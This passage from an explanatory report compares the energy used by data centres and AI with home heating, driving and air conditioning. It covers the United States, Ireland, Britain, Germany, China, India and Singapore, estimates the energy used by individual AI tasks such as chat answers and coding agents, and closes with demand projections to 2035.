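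The efficiency of heat pumps explains only part of that gap, because many electrically heated homes use simple resistance heaters, which save just the 10% of energy that a boiler loses. The main other reason is probably climate. Electric heating is more common in warm places, and homes in the South average 20.8 million Btu for heating, compared with 55.4 million in the Midwest. Size also matters, since a flat in a large building needs only 9.1 million Btu.

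Home heating uses 5.3 times as much final energy as data centres but only about 2.5 times as much primary energy, because primary energy includes the energy power plants lose in generating electricity for data centres.

If heat pumps supplied all the heat American homes now get, and delivered three units of heat per unit of electricity, they would use about 360 TWh. Electricity use for heating would more than double, but final energy use for heating would fall from 4.0 quads to 1.2. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because heat pumps are less efficient in very cold weather.

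### Why transport dominates final energy but shrinks as useful energy

Transport accounts for only 0.2% of US electricity sales in EIA's figures, mostly for public transit. This excludes most electric car charging, because charging at home counts as household use. Data centres used nine times as much electricity as electric cars and light trucks, which used about 24 TWh according to a summary of EIA data in Mansfield Energy's *How America’s Energy Markets Have Evolved Over Time*.

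Transport in the United States uses 27 quads of final energy, about 35 times as much as data centres. Cars and light trucks alone use 20 times as much as data centres.

Most of this energy is lost as heat. An engine burns fuel to make heat, turns some of the heat into motion and loses the rest through the exhaust and radiator. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Estimated United States Transportation Energy Use in 2005* (2011) estimates that US transport used about 31 quads of energy, of which 7.4 quads did useful work and 24 were lost. The data are old, but the useful share of 24% is close to the common rule of thumb of a quarter for petrol cars. It is an average for all transport, so it may be less accurate for aircraft.

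Cars and light trucks use 15 quads of energy and convert 24% of it, or 3.6 quads, into motion. Home heating uses only 4.0 quads and delivers about 3.7 quads of warmth. Cars and light trucks therefore use nearly four times as much final energy as home heating but provide about the same amount of useful energy. Boilers are more efficient because they are meant to produce heat, which engines lose as waste.

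Cars and light trucks use 20 times as much final energy as data centres, 9 times as much primary energy and about 7 times as much useful energy. The useful-energy ratio is the least reliable, because electricity delivered to a computer is not directly comparable to motion. But a different calculation gives a similar result. An electric car needs about a third of the energy of a petrol car, so if every American car and light truck were electric, they would use about 1,470 TWh a year, 6.5 times as much as data centres did in 2025.

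### Could AI change how much energy the other sectors use?

All these comparisons treat AI as one more user of energy beside the others. He and colleagues argue that its larger effect could be on energy use in commercial buildings, factories and freight, where it changes how people work. They model the change in a sector's energy use like this:

change = energy affected × [(1 − efficiency gain) × (1 + rebound) − 1] + energy for new services

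Rebound is the extra activity that follows when something becomes cheaper. If AI cuts the fuel needed per delivery by 10%, but cheaper deliveries lead customers to order 20% more, total fuel use rises by 8% (0.9 × 1.2 = 1.08). With a 10% efficiency gain, energy use rises if activity grows by more than about 11%.

Using a model, He and colleagues estimate that full adoption of AI in the United States would save 0.22 quads in commercial buildings but add 1.25 quads in industry and 1.12 quads in commercial transport. The net increase would be 2.16 quads, with a 90% range of 0.52 to 4.12. They describe this as several times the 0.6 quads that data centres use.

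Whether the result is an increase or a decrease depends on the assumed rebound. He and colleagues assume much stronger rebound in industry and transport than in commercial buildings. They base this on research into other technologies and acknowledge that no AI-specific estimates exist for these sectors. Cheaper freight plausibly leads to more freight, but the assumed size of the effect is close to a guess.

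"Several times" also depends on whether energy is measured as final or primary. The 0.6 quads is final energy for 2023, all of it electricity, whereas much of the increase in industry and transport would be fuel. In primary energy, data centres used about 1.9 quads in 2025, not far below the 2.16 quads. Full adoption would also need more data centres, so today's consumption is the wrong comparison.

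### Greenhouse gas emissions

The emissions column covers only carbon dioxide from burning fuel in vehicles, homes and power plants. A quad of natural gas releases about 53 million tonnes, and a quad of petrol or jet fuel releases a little over 70 million. The emissions figure for cars excludes the ethanol blended into petrol, as national inventories do.

Electricity's emissions depend on the mix of power plants. Coal supplied 17% of US generation in 2025, and gas supplies close to 40%, according to EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026). Coal plants emit roughly 1 kg of carbon dioxide per kWh and gas plants 0.4 kg, so each kWh delivered causes about 0.35 kg after grid losses are included. The Harvard-led study of hyperscale data centres implies 0.31 kg, so this estimate may be slightly high for data centres.

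Data centres caused about 80 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, of which AI caused 20 to 25 million. Home heating causes about three times as much as data centres, and cars and light trucks about thirteen times as much. Both ratios are smaller than those for final energy because coal and gas plants burn more than one unit of fuel for each unit of electricity they deliver. The difference would be larger if nuclear, wind and solar power did not supply over a third of US electricity.

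Counting other greenhouse gases would increase the figures in some rows more than others. Methane leaks from gas wells and pipes add to the emissions from gas heating and gas-fired electricity, and many air conditioners contain refrigerants that strongly warm the climate if they escape.

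## How does the comparison differ in other countries?

Irish data centres use nearly as much electricity as all the country's homes. In most other countries, data centres use at most a few per cent of the electricity. The table also gives data centres' share of final energy. The figures for countries other than Ireland and the United States are rounded, and some are several years old.

| Country | Year | Share of electricity | Share of final energy |
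|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 2025 | 23% | about 5% |
| Singapore | 2020 | 7% | – |
| United States | 2025 | 5.4% | 1% |
| Germany | 2024 | 4% | 0.9% |
| United Kingdom | about 2024 | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| China | 2025 | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| India | about 2024 | under 1% | under 0.2% |

### Ireland

Ireland's data centres used 7.7 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, or 23% of all metered electricity, according to the Central Statistics Office. In 2015 they used 1.2 TWh, or 5%. Their consumption rose by 10% in 2025, compared with 2% for all other customers.

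Homes used 28% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2025. They use much more in winter than in summer, while data centres' use barely changes with the seasons. CSO's *Metered Electricity Consumption 2025* (2026) puts homes' use at 9.1 TWh, with 31% of it in January to March and 21% in July to September. Homes therefore used about 2.8 TWh in the winter quarter, when data centres used 1.8 TWh, and about 1.9 TWh in the summer quarter, when data centres used just under 2.0 TWh. So Ireland's data centres probably used slightly more electricity than all its homes that summer.

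Both totals are approximate. The meter data don't identify data centres, so CSO looks for them by searching for operators' names, reading industry reports and checking which businesses the largest customers run. This search could easily miss a server room inside an office building. The household figure is slightly too high, because CSO includes some farms and small shops that pay household tariffs.

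Other Irish figures are based on a different national total for electricity demand. The Irish Times' *Ireland still relies on fossil fuel for almost 80% of energy* (2026) puts data centres' share in 2025 at 22.5%. This figure probably comes from the Sustainable Energy Authority of Ireland (SEAI), the national energy agency, whose total is about 1 TWh higher than CSO's. The choice of total makes a bigger difference to data centres' share of growth. SEAI's *Energy in Ireland* (2025) attributes 88% of the increase in electricity demand since 2015 to data centres, compared with 79% in CSO's figures for the same years.

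SEAI's figures for 2024, the latest full set, give data centres' share of all Irish energy.

1. Heat demand was 50.6 TWh, which was 35.1% of the energy delivered to users. The total was therefore about 144 TWh.
2. Electricity demand was 32.9 TWh, or 22.8% of that total.
3. Data centres used 21.2% of the electricity, and 21.2% of 22.8% is 4.8%.

With 7.7 TWh in 2025 and a similar national total, the share would be about 5.3%.

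| Irish energy use, 2024 | TWh | Share of final energy | Compared with data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres | 7.0 | 4.8% | 1 |
| Home heat | 22.3 | 15% | 3.2 times |
| All heat, including industry | 50.6 | 35% | 7.3 times |
| Private cars | 25.1 | 17% | 3.6 times |
| Lorries | 10.0 | 7% | 1.4 times |
| International flights | 12.9 | 9% | 1.9 times |
| All transport | 61.0 | 42% | 8.7 times |

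The transport rows come from SEAI's figures for each type of vehicle, converted from tonnes of oil equivalent. The heat rows seem to leave out electric heaters, because SEAI's shares for heat, transport and electricity already add up to 100%. Home heating is therefore somewhat larger than the table shows.

SEAI also counts fuel for international flights as part of transport, whereas the EU's scheme lists it separately. If that fuel is excluded, data centres' share of Irish energy use in 2024 is 5.3% rather than 4.8%.

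In Ireland, cars use 3.6 times as much energy as data centres, compared with about 20 times as much in the United States. Irish data centres also use more than three times as much energy as the country's public transport. Based on sector totals in SEAI's *Energy in Ireland* (2024), they used nearly twice as much energy as farming and fishing in 2023 and accounted for 28% of the energy used by services. Across the EU, data centres account for about 5% of the energy used by services.

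If Ireland switched entirely to electric cars and heat pumps, the gap would nearly close, because each would use roughly as much electricity as data centres do now. Irish cars travelled 40 billion kilometres in 2024, so an all-electric fleet using 0.2 kWh per kilometre would need about 8 TWh a year. Heat pumps that delivered three units of heat per unit of electricity could supply the heat homes use now with about 7 TWh a year.

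Data centres look larger when energy use is measured as primary energy, which includes the losses in generating and distributing electricity. In 2023, Ireland lost 21.7 TWh in delivering about 31.5 TWh of electricity, so each delivered unit took about 1.7 units of primary energy. At that rate, data centres used 13 TWh of primary energy in 2025, or 8% of the 163.1 TWh reported in SEAI's *First Look* (2026). The true figure is probably a little lower, because Ireland has since added wind and solar power and imported more electricity, all of which SEAI counts without conversion losses. The American ratio is higher, at about 2.5, mainly because the United States gets more of its electricity from fuel-burning and nuclear plants.

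SEAI's *National Energy Balance* (2026) shows that Ireland's total energy use fell by 2.2% in 2025, while its electricity supply rose by 3.6%. Emissions from electricity fell by 8.4%, partly because Ireland imported more power, and emissions from British power stations count as British. If data centres' share of electricity emissions matched their share of electricity use, they caused about 1.4 million tonnes in both 2024 and 2025, even though they used 10% more electricity in 2025.

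News coverage often expresses the growth in data centres' electricity use as a number of homes. Paul Deane, an energy researcher at University College Cork, likened the 2025 increase to adding about 160,000 homes to the grid, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centre power surge equivalent to adding 160,000 homes to grid* (2026). This comparison covers only electricity, which was about 27% of household energy in 2023. Most of the energy an Irish home uses is oil, gas or other fuel for heating. Measured by all the energy a home uses, the increase was equivalent to fewer than 50,000 homes.

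Irish data centres have grown quickly, but not as quickly as the IEA once expected. Business Post's *Data centres to consume a third of Ireland's electricity by 2026* reported an IEA forecast that their share of the country's electricity use would rise from 17% in 2022 to 32% in 2026. If other customers' use stayed the same, data centres would have to use about 12 TWh in 2026 to reach that share, 55% more than the year before.

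### The United Kingdom, Germany and China

The British government has estimated that data centres use about 2.5% of the country's electricity. That is around 7 TWh, close to what Irish data centres use, although Britain has more than twelve times as many people. Electricity makes up about a fifth of Britain's final energy use, so data centres account for roughly 0.5% of it.

The official tables, *Energy Consumption in the UK*, divide each sector's energy by end use. Households use a little over a quarter of final energy, and about four fifths of that goes on heating rooms and water. Home heating therefore takes about 21% of final energy, some 40 times as much as data centres. Transport takes about 40%, some 80 times as much as data centres. The tables' "computing" line for services includes ordinary office machines, so it doesn't isolate data centres.

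Germany's energy statistics come closest to allowing a direct comparison between AI and heating. The Working Group on Energy Balances, which compiles them, divides the whole economy's final energy use into space heating, hot water, process heat, cooling, mechanical energy, lighting, and information and communication technology. Mechanical energy, which includes driving and factory motors, accounts for well over a third of the total. Space heating accounts for about a quarter, and information and communication technology for between 2% and 3%.

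This last category includes televisions, phones and office computers as well as data centres, but the energy used to cool data centres is counted under cooling. The Borderstep Institute, a German research organisation, estimates that data centres and smaller server installations in Germany used about 20 TWh in 2024. That is about 4% of the country's electricity and 0.9% of its final energy. Space heating uses nearly 30 times as much.

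China ranks second in the world for data centre electricity use, but its economy uses so much electricity that data centres account for only a small share. The IEA's estimate of 117 TWh for 2025 is about 1.1% of the country's electricity. Electricity makes up more than a quarter of China's final energy use, a larger share than in Britain or Ireland, so data centres account for about 0.3% of final energy use. IDCA's lower estimate of 74 TWh would make that share 0.2%.

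Industry uses over half of final energy in China, a far larger share than in the other countries here. Transport uses only about a seventh, but that is still close to 50 times as much as data centres use. Cities in the north have district heating, in which large boilers or power stations pipe hot water to whole neighbourhoods. Researchers at Tsinghua University estimate that this uses the equivalent of roughly 200 million tonnes of coal a year, or about 1,600 TWh. That is about 14 times as much energy as China's data centres use, although the ratio slightly understates data centres' relative use because the heating figure is primary energy. Many homes further south have no central heating, and people there use air conditioners and portable heaters in winter.

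### Hot countries: India and Singapore

Most Indian homes need little or no heating, so cooling is the natural comparison. The IEA has estimated that space cooling uses nearly a tenth of India's electricity. Estimates for data centres are below 1%, so cooling uses roughly ten times as much or more.

Cooling is also concentrated in the hottest months. India's electricity demand reached a then-record 250 gigawatts during a heatwave at the end of May 2024. Fans, air coolers and air conditioners all raise demand on such days, while data centres' use changes little. Only about one Indian household in ten has an air conditioner, so this summer peak could grow a lot.

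Cooling makes up a much smaller share of India's total energy use than of its electricity use. Cooking is the largest use of energy in Indian homes, because many families still burn firewood and other biomass on stoves that waste most of the heat.

Singapore is hot all year and has a large cluster of data centres. The government estimates that they used 7% of the country's electricity in 2020, or about 3.6 TWh. In the same period, households used about a sixth of the country's electricity, and air conditioning used roughly a quarter of that, according to a government study of household energy. Home air conditioning therefore used about 4% of Singapore's electricity, considerably less than data centres, whereas in the United States it uses more than data centres do.

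The result for Singapore depends on counting only homes. Most people there live in compact flats, while offices, shopping centres and hotels run large cooling systems all year. Cooling all buildings very probably uses more electricity than data centres do. Singapore's data centres also need a lot of cooling, because the outside air is rarely cool enough to cool them without chillers. In Ireland, operators can use outside air for much of the year.

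### Data centre electricity per person

According to the IEA, data centres used 540 kWh of electricity per person in the United States in 2024 and less than 1 kWh per person in Africa. The figures below for China, Europe and Japan are calculated from its forecasts. For example, the IEA expects data centre consumption in China to rise by 175 TWh, or 170%, by 2030, which implies about 103 TWh in 2024.

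| Country or region, 2024 | Data centres (TWh) | Per person (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 7 | 1,300 |
| United States | 183 | 540 |
| Japan | about 19 | about 150 |
| Europe | about 65 | about 100 |
| China | about 103 | about 75 |
| World | 415 | about 50 |
| Africa | under 1.5 | under 1 |

The IEA projects that the US level will be over 1,200 kWh per person in 2030, and its growth figures imply about 280 kWh per person in Japan by then. The US level would be roughly four times Japan's, so these figures don't support the IEA's description of it as "one order of magnitude higher than any other region in the world".

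Small countries with many data centres can also be far above their regional average. Ireland's data centres already used more than 1,200 kWh of electricity per person in 2024. Singapore's used about 620 kWh per person in 2020, which was more than the American figure for 2024. In Africa, the IEA expects South Africa to exceed 25 kWh per person in 2030, more than 15 times the continent's average.

The IEA also notes that 1,200 kWh of data-centre electricity per person is about 10% of an American household's yearly electricity use. This is easy to misread because it compares a figure per person with one per household. An average American household has about 2.5 people, so data centres would use around 3,000 kWh per household, or 25% of what the household uses itself.

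### Computing for users in other countries

Energy statistics assign a server's electricity to the country where the server is, so this electricity per person doesn't measure how much computing the people of a country use. A request from a phone in Paris may go to a server in Dublin, and a company can train an AI model in one country and offer it in a hundred others.

Ireland's data centres do much of their work for users abroad. SEAI's *Our high energy demand system costs more missed targets* links their growth to the country's role as a hub of international business. No official figure gives the foreign share, but it can be estimated roughly. If people in Ireland each accounted for about 100 kWh of data centre electricity a year, the European average, they would need 0.5 TWh, or 7% of what the country's data centres used in 2025. At the American average of 540 kWh, they would need about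 3 TWh, which still leaves more than 60% for users elsewhere. Like the Irish average, these two don't separate domestic from foreign use. American data centres also serve users abroad, for example, so the true share could lie outside this range.

Per-person figures understate how much data centre electricity people use in countries with few data centres. People in much of Africa use search engines, video services and chatbots that run partly on servers in Europe or the United States. The figure for their data centre use, less than 1 kWh per person, leaves out the electricity those servers use.

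National energy accounts list fuel for international shipping separately from a country's own consumption. Singapore sold about 55 million tonnes of marine fuel in 2024, which contained roughly 600 TWh of energy, more than all the world's data centres used that year. If statisticians counted that fuel as Singapore's own consumption, it would far exceed everything else in the country's energy budget. They make no such exception for computing, so a data centre in Ireland that serves all of Europe counts entirely towards Ireland's total.

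Allocating the electricity by users' location instead would shrink Ireland's share and raise the shares of countries that import computing. Statisticians would need to know where each server's users are, and operators don't publish this. It is also unclear how to allocate the electricity used for training, which happens before a model has any users. Home heating doesn't have this problem, because the energy is used where the residents live.

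Data centres draw power from the local grid regardless of whom they serve. Ireland has to supply the 7.7 TWh with its own power stations, wind farms and import cables. Data centres' share of Irish electricity is therefore a good measure of the burden on the grid, but not of how much computing Irish people use.

### Why countries differ

Home heating uses about 40 times as much energy as data centres in Britain, but only about three times as much in Ireland. This is almost entirely because companies have built many more data centres per person in Ireland. Data centres use about 1,300 kWh per person a year in Ireland and 100 kWh in Britain. Home heating uses similar amounts in both countries, roughly 4,100 kWh per person a year in Ireland and 4,400 kWh in Britain. The two countries have similar climates, and both heat most homes with fuel.

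Car use explains much of the contrast with the United States. Private cars use about 4,700 kWh of energy per person in Ireland, while American cars and light trucks use about 13,000 kWh because Americans drive more, in larger vehicles. Irish data centres also use more than twice as much electricity per person as American ones, which further narrows the gap between cars and data centres in Ireland.

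The fuel people use for heating affects comparisons of electricity use more than comparisons of total energy use. Fossil fuels met 90% of Irish heat demand in 2024, but most Norwegian homes have electric heating, so heating makes up a large part of electricity use there. A data centre that used the same amount of electricity in either country would therefore look smaller relative to household electricity use in Norway, even if people in both countries kept their rooms equally warm.

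Whether a country uses more energy for heating or cooling depends on its climate, but how much it uses also depends on what people can afford. Singapore and much of India are hot enough for year-round cooling, yet most homes in Singapore have air conditioners and most in India don't. If Indian incomes keep rising, the energy used for cooling there could grow by far more than data centres use today.

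## How does one person's AI use compare with heating a home or driving a car?

Someone who asks a chatbot twenty questions a day uses less than 0.01 kilowatt-hours (kWh) of electricity. A 20 km drive in a typical American petrol car takes about 20 kWh. But people who run AI agents all day or make a lot of AI video can use 300 or 400 times as much as the chat user, nearly as much as an electric car needs for the same drive.

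### MacKay's method

In *Sustainable Energy* (2008), the British physicist David MacKay counted every activity in kilowatt-hours per person per day. He wanted figures that readers anywhere could compare, and national totals mostly reflect a country's size. For example, Denmark gets 5 kWh per person per day from burning waste and Britain gets 0.3, a contrast that national totals would hide.

A 40-watt bulb left on all day uses about 1 kWh. MacKay's Science Council article, *Saving the planet by numbers*, puts a hot bath at 5 kWh and the whole British lifestyle at 125 kWh per person per day. MacKay (2011) gives the American figure as 250 kWh in *Sustainable Energy without the Hot Air*.

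The table sets MacKay's entries for heating and driving beside more recent averages, which come from dividing national totals by population.

| kWh per person per day | MacKay, 2008 | Recent averages |
|---|---|---|
| Heating rooms and water | 36 | 12 in Britain, 15 in the United States |
| Driving | 40 | 13 in Ireland, 36 in the United States |

Energy use hasn't fallen as much as the table suggests. MacKay's heating entry includes workplaces and cooking, while the recent figures cover only homes. His driving entry is for someone who drives 50 km every day, which most people don't. Road transport in Britain, including lorries, used 22.5 kWh per person per day in 2006, according to the chapter of MacKay's book that Life Itself hosts online.

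### Energy per AI task

Text questions are the best-measured use of AI. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant uses 0.24 watt-hours (Wh), or 0.00024 kWh. A television uses that much in nine seconds. They metered the servers in Google's data centres, and the AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh of the total. The total includes idle machines, cooling and other overheads, but excludes training, the internet connection and the user's device.

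Google calculates this "median" in an unusual way. It averages the energy per prompt for each of its models, ranks the models by that average, and reports the average for the model that handles the middle prompt. Prompts that go to models that use more energy therefore barely affect the result. The figure also goes out of date quickly. A year earlier, the median prompt used about 8 Wh, 33 times as much.

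The IEA puts the electricity used for a text answer at 0.05 to 0.31 Wh, depending on the model, but counts only the graphics chips. Data scientist Hannah Ritchie doubles these figures in *How much electricity does AI consume?* to allow for the rest of the data centre, giving roughly 0.1 to 0.6 Wh.

Harder tasks use far more energy. One model in the IEA's comparison used 0.05 Wh for a plain answer and 7.6 Wh with reasoning, which makes it work through a problem at length before it answers. An AI agent, which plans a task and carries it out in several steps using other software, used about 1.1 Wh without reasoning and 50 Wh with it. The IEA assumed only four to six model calls per task, so these were fairly small jobs.

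*TokWatt* adjusts published estimates to cover both servers and building overheads, then takes the median for each task:

| Task | Median (Wh) | Range (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Short chat answer | 0.34 | 0.16–0.99 |
| One image | 1.2 | 0.63–13 |
| Question about a long document | 2.9 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Answer with reasoning | 4.7 | 1.1–34 |
| One short video clip | 124 | 4.3–944 |
| One task for a coding agent | 150 | 60–290 |

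The first row is fairly reliable, because five separate estimates for mainstream chat systems fall between 0.24 and 0.42 Wh. The agent row is based on one person's records.

The range for video is wide because energy use depends on resolution, frame count and how many passes the model makes over each clip. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports measurements of 7 to 320 Wh per clip, and a 20-fold spread between image models. *Video Killed the Energy Budget* (2025) finds an even wider range across seven open models, from 0.14 Wh to over 415 Wh. The lightest model makes 4 passes, while others make 60 or more. Sources disagree about which model the highest estimate, 944 Wh, describes. Ritchie (2025), in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT or Gemini?*, attributes it to OpenAI's Sora, but *TokWatt* lists it under CogVideoX, an open model. No company has published measurements for a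 leading commercial video generator.

### Why coding agents use so much

Each time a coding agent opens a file or runs a command, the model re-reads the whole conversation. This re-reading accounts for 94.8% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) in the coding sessions that *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) analyses. It takes less energy than reading new text because the servers store their earlier calculations, but nobody outside the AI companies knows how much less.

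Couch (2026), in *Electricity use of AI coding agents*, gets round this by assuming that energy use follows price. The research group Epoch AI had estimated 40 Wh for a query with 100,000 tokens of input and about 530 of output. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, charges five times as much for output as for input. If output also takes five times the energy, then

energy per million input tokens = 40 ÷ (0.1 + 5 × 0.00053) ≈ 390 Wh

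Stored text is priced at a tenth of the rate for new text, so Couch estimates that it uses 39 Wh per million tokens. By that estimate, Couch's median session with Claude Code used 41 Wh and the median working day used 1,300 Wh. Couch calls this "napkin math", and prices reflect business strategy as well as energy use.

Climate scientist Zeke Hausfather kept a longer record for *The real energy use of agentic AI* (The Climate Brink, 2026). Over eight weeks, 1,138 typed prompts led to more than 14,000 model calls and used about 170 kWh, or 3.0 kWh a day. The plausible range is wide, at 1.2 to 5.9 kWh a day, mostly because of uncertainty about re-reading. Use reached 11 kWh on the busiest day.

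Some projects use even more. *WFDB-x* (2026) describes software that one main agent and 166 sub-agents wrote in 15 days, reading 4.73 billion tokens. Even if all those tokens were stored text, reading them took about 184 kWh at Couch's rate, or 12 kWh a day.

### Three daily budgets

The light chat user in this comparison asks 20 short questions and makes one image, which takes 0.008 kWh. The heavy agent user uses 3.0 kWh, the same as Hausfather's average. The video maker generates 20 short clips and 20 images, which takes 2.5 kWh.

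The household figures are for the United States and assume 2.5 people per home:

- **Winter heating.** The average gas-heated home uses about 13,700 kWh a year for heating. If nearly all of that falls within 150 days, a winter day takes 91 kWh, or 37 kWh per person.
- **Air conditioning.** The average air-conditioned home uses about 2,300 kWh a year for cooling, a quarter of it in July. A July day takes 19 kWh, or 7.5 kWh per person.
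- **A 20 km drive.** Hausfather's figures for typical cars give 20 kWh of petrol or 3.7 kWh of electricity. A small European petrol car might need 12 kWh.

| Activity | kWh | Compared with light chat user | Compared with heavy agent user | Compared with video maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter heating, gas | 37 | 4,600 times | 12 times | 15 times |
| 20 km, petrol car | 20 | 2,500 times | 7 times | 8 times |
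| Air conditioning, July | 7.5 | 900 times | 2.5 times | 3 times |
| 20 km, electric car | 3.7 | 460 times | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |

Even at the top of *TokWatt*'s ranges, the light user's day takes 0.033 kWh, under 1% of what the electric car uses on its drive. The uncertainty in these estimates matters much more for the video maker, whose day could take anywhere from 0.1 to 19 kWh. The high end is about as much energy as the petrol car uses.

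The comparison also depends on how energy is measured and over what period. In primary energy, which includes the losses at power plants, the petrol drive uses only about three times as much as the agent user's day, rather than seven. Heating stops in spring, but people can use agents all year. Someone who used 3.0 kWh on agents every day would use 1,100 kWh in a year, a fifth of one person's share of gas heating. A heat pump could supply the same heat on the winter day with about 11 kWh per person instead of 37.

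Hausfather estimates that a year of such use causes about 370 kg of greenhouse gas emissions. That is 8% of what a typical American petrol car emits in a year, or about half of one passenger's emissions from a return flight between San Francisco and New York. Much of this use is for work, so one could reasonably count those emissions as the employer's.

### The argument that chatbot use is negligible

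Ritchie and the writer Andy Masley argue that people who care about the climate have no reason to feel guilty about asking a chatbot questions. Ritchie's calculation in *What's the carbon footprint of using ChatGPT?* used deliberately high figures, including 3 Wh per question, about ten times the estimates that followed. Ten questions a day, at 3 grams of carbon dioxide each, add 11 kg a year to a British person's footprint of about 7 tonnes, an increase of 0.16%. Changes to heating, driving, flying or diet can often save tonnes.

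Masley argues in *A short summary of my argument that using ChatGPT isn't bad* that an American would have to send about 1,000 prompts a day to raise their emissions by 1%. Reading the answers would take six and a half hours, and their total emissions would probably fall because they wouldn't be driving or shopping during that time.

Masley also argues that a tiny share of each person's emissions is still a tiny share of the world's, in answer to the common reply that small amounts add up when millions of people use chatbots. Emissions from chatbots do add up, but so do emissions from everything else those people do.

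The argument is convincing for ordinary text chat, because skipping one 20 km petrol drive saves as much energy as skipping about 60,000 short answers. Neither writer claims that AI's total energy use is unimportant, and Ritchie excludes people who make a lot of video.

The time argument depends on a person being able to read only so many answers in a day, so it doesn't extend to agents, which can run for hours with nobody reading their output. Hausfather's prompts each set off about 12 model calls on average, and several agents can run at once.

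### What the figures per question leave out

**Training and idle capacity.** Idle machines add little to the energy used by chat, only 10% of Google's figure. Training and other development work matter more. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an Epoch AI guide, estimates that a message to a free chatbot uses 0.6 Wh, including a share of development. An American household would need to send over 400 of these messages a day to raise its electricity use by 1%.

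Counting the energy used to develop the model raises the figure but doesn't change the conclusion. Training Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). Epoch AI found that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development computing at three AI companies, so developing a model of that size might take 1.2 TWh or more. Spread over a year of ChatGPT's 2.5 billion daily prompts, that adds about 1.4 Wh to each. The light user's daily total rises to about 0.035 kWh, still only 1% of the electric drive. The share per prompt would be much larger for a company with few users.

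**Agents.** Hausfather's 1,138 prompts would have used about 0.3 kWh at the published rate for chat, rather than 170 kWh. The median energy per prompt doesn't reflect this kind of use as long as most prompts are simple. Ritchie now accepts this, and estimates that 24 agent tasks a day would use 2.4 kWh, which she calls "not nothing". It is unclear how many people work this way. Over 90% of American AI users rely on free chatbots, according to Ostrovsky, but a single agent task uses more energy than a whole day of chat.

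Search engines add AI summaries to results without being asked, and social networks use AI to choose posts and target advertisements. Ritchie thinks this unrequested AI probably uses far more energy than the average person's chatbot questions. The Bennett School (2025), at the University of Cambridge, suggests that individual chatbot use may be as little as 3% of all AI use, but it made that estimate before coding agents became common.

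No one can count their own share of this, but dividing the total by the population, as MacKay does, gives an average. AI used at most about 155 TWh worldwide in 2025, or 0.05 kWh per person per day. In the United States, 60 to 70 TWh comes to about 0.5 kWh per person per day, though some of that was for users abroad. This includes training, idle machines and AI that people didn't choose. It is about 65 times the light user's budget, but only a seventh of the energy used in a 20 km electric drive and about a seventieth of what the average American uses for driving.

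### How small queries and large totals fit together

The IEA estimates that answering all the world's web searches, about 10 billion a day, with simple AI text would take less than 4 TWh a year. That averages a little over one search and about 1.2 Wh per person per day. The total equals the electricity used by 345,000 American homes.

Energy use that is trivial for each person can still add up to a good part of a large power plant's output. By *TokWatt*'s conversion, a billion people who each use 24 Wh a day draw an average of 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor.

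But simple questions can't account for most of AI's electricity. If each answer uses 0.34 Wh, 155 TWh a year would be enough for about 150 answers a day for every person on Earth. Kauf (2026) similarly argues in *Powering the Digital Economy*, a presentation for the IEA, that the electricity all data centres use could generate more text than the world's adults could read.

About 3.3 million people who used AI as heavily as Hausfather does would use as much electricity as the IEA's 10 billion daily searches. If a billion people each asked 20 short questions and gave agents ten tasks a day, they would use about 550 TWh a year by *TokWatt*'s figures, more than 99% of it for the agent tasks. That is nearly as much electricity as Gartner expects all the world's data centres to use in 2026.

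## Will data centres, air conditioning or electric vehicles add the most demand by 2035?

Worldwide, air conditioning and electric vehicles will probably each add more than twice as much electricity demand as data centres by 2035. The IEA projects increases of about 1,700 TWh for cooling, 2,000 TWh for electric vehicles and 700 TWh for data centres. In the United States, data centres will very probably add the most.

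| Use | About 2025 (TWh) | 2035 (TWh) | Increase (TWh) | Year of 2035 projection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooling of buildings | 3,000 | 4,700 | 1,700 | 2026 |
| Cooling, heat-wave case | 3,000 | 5,400 | 2,400 | 2026 |
| Electric vehicles | 180 | 2,200 | 2,000 | 2024 |
| Data centres, Base Case | 485 | about 1,200 | about 700 | 2025 |
| Data centres, Lift-Off | 485 | over 1,700 | over 1,200 | 2025 |
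| Data centres, High Efficiency | 485 | 970 | 485 | 2025 |
| Data centres, Headwinds | 485 | 700 | 215 | 2025 |

The first and third rows use the IEA's Stated Policies Scenario. The scenario includes policies that governments have firmly developed, even if they are not yet in force, but it doesn't assume that governments will meet all their pledges. The data centre rows come from a separate set of cases, and the Base Case is the closest of these to the Stated Policies Scenario.

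The electric vehicle projection, from the IEA's 2024 *Global EV Outlook*, is the oldest. A year later, the IEA roughly halved the share of American car sales it expected to be electric in 2030, so electric vehicles' lead over cooling is too small to rely on.

### What grew in 2025

World electricity demand rose by about 800 TWh, or 3%, in 2025, according to the IEA. Data centres accounted for about 70 TWh, or 9%, of the rise. Transport accounted for more than 80 TWh, or over 10%, up from an average share of 4% over the previous decade. Buildings accounted for about 350 TWh, or nearly 45%. That includes data centres, so everything else in buildings, including air conditioners, heat pumps and kitchen appliances, added about 280 TWh.

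Mild weather limited demand for cooling that year. Cooling degree days, which measure how far and for how long temperatures exceed a comfortable level, fell by over 6% worldwide. In India, an early and intense monsoon reduced the need for air conditioning and for pumping water onto fields. India's electricity demand rose by only 1.4%, after growing by more than 6% a year for the previous four years. One year's growth in cooling demand is therefore a poor basis for forecasting the next ten years.

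In the United States, data centres accounted for about half of the rise in electricity demand. The IEA's totals imply that American data centres added 41 TWh, while the country's demand grew by 2%, or about 80 TWh. China's demand grew by about 460 TWh, of which data centres added only about 14 TWh, or 3%. Data centres make up so much of American growth partly because other demand there is growing slowly.

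### Cooling: more heat and higher incomes

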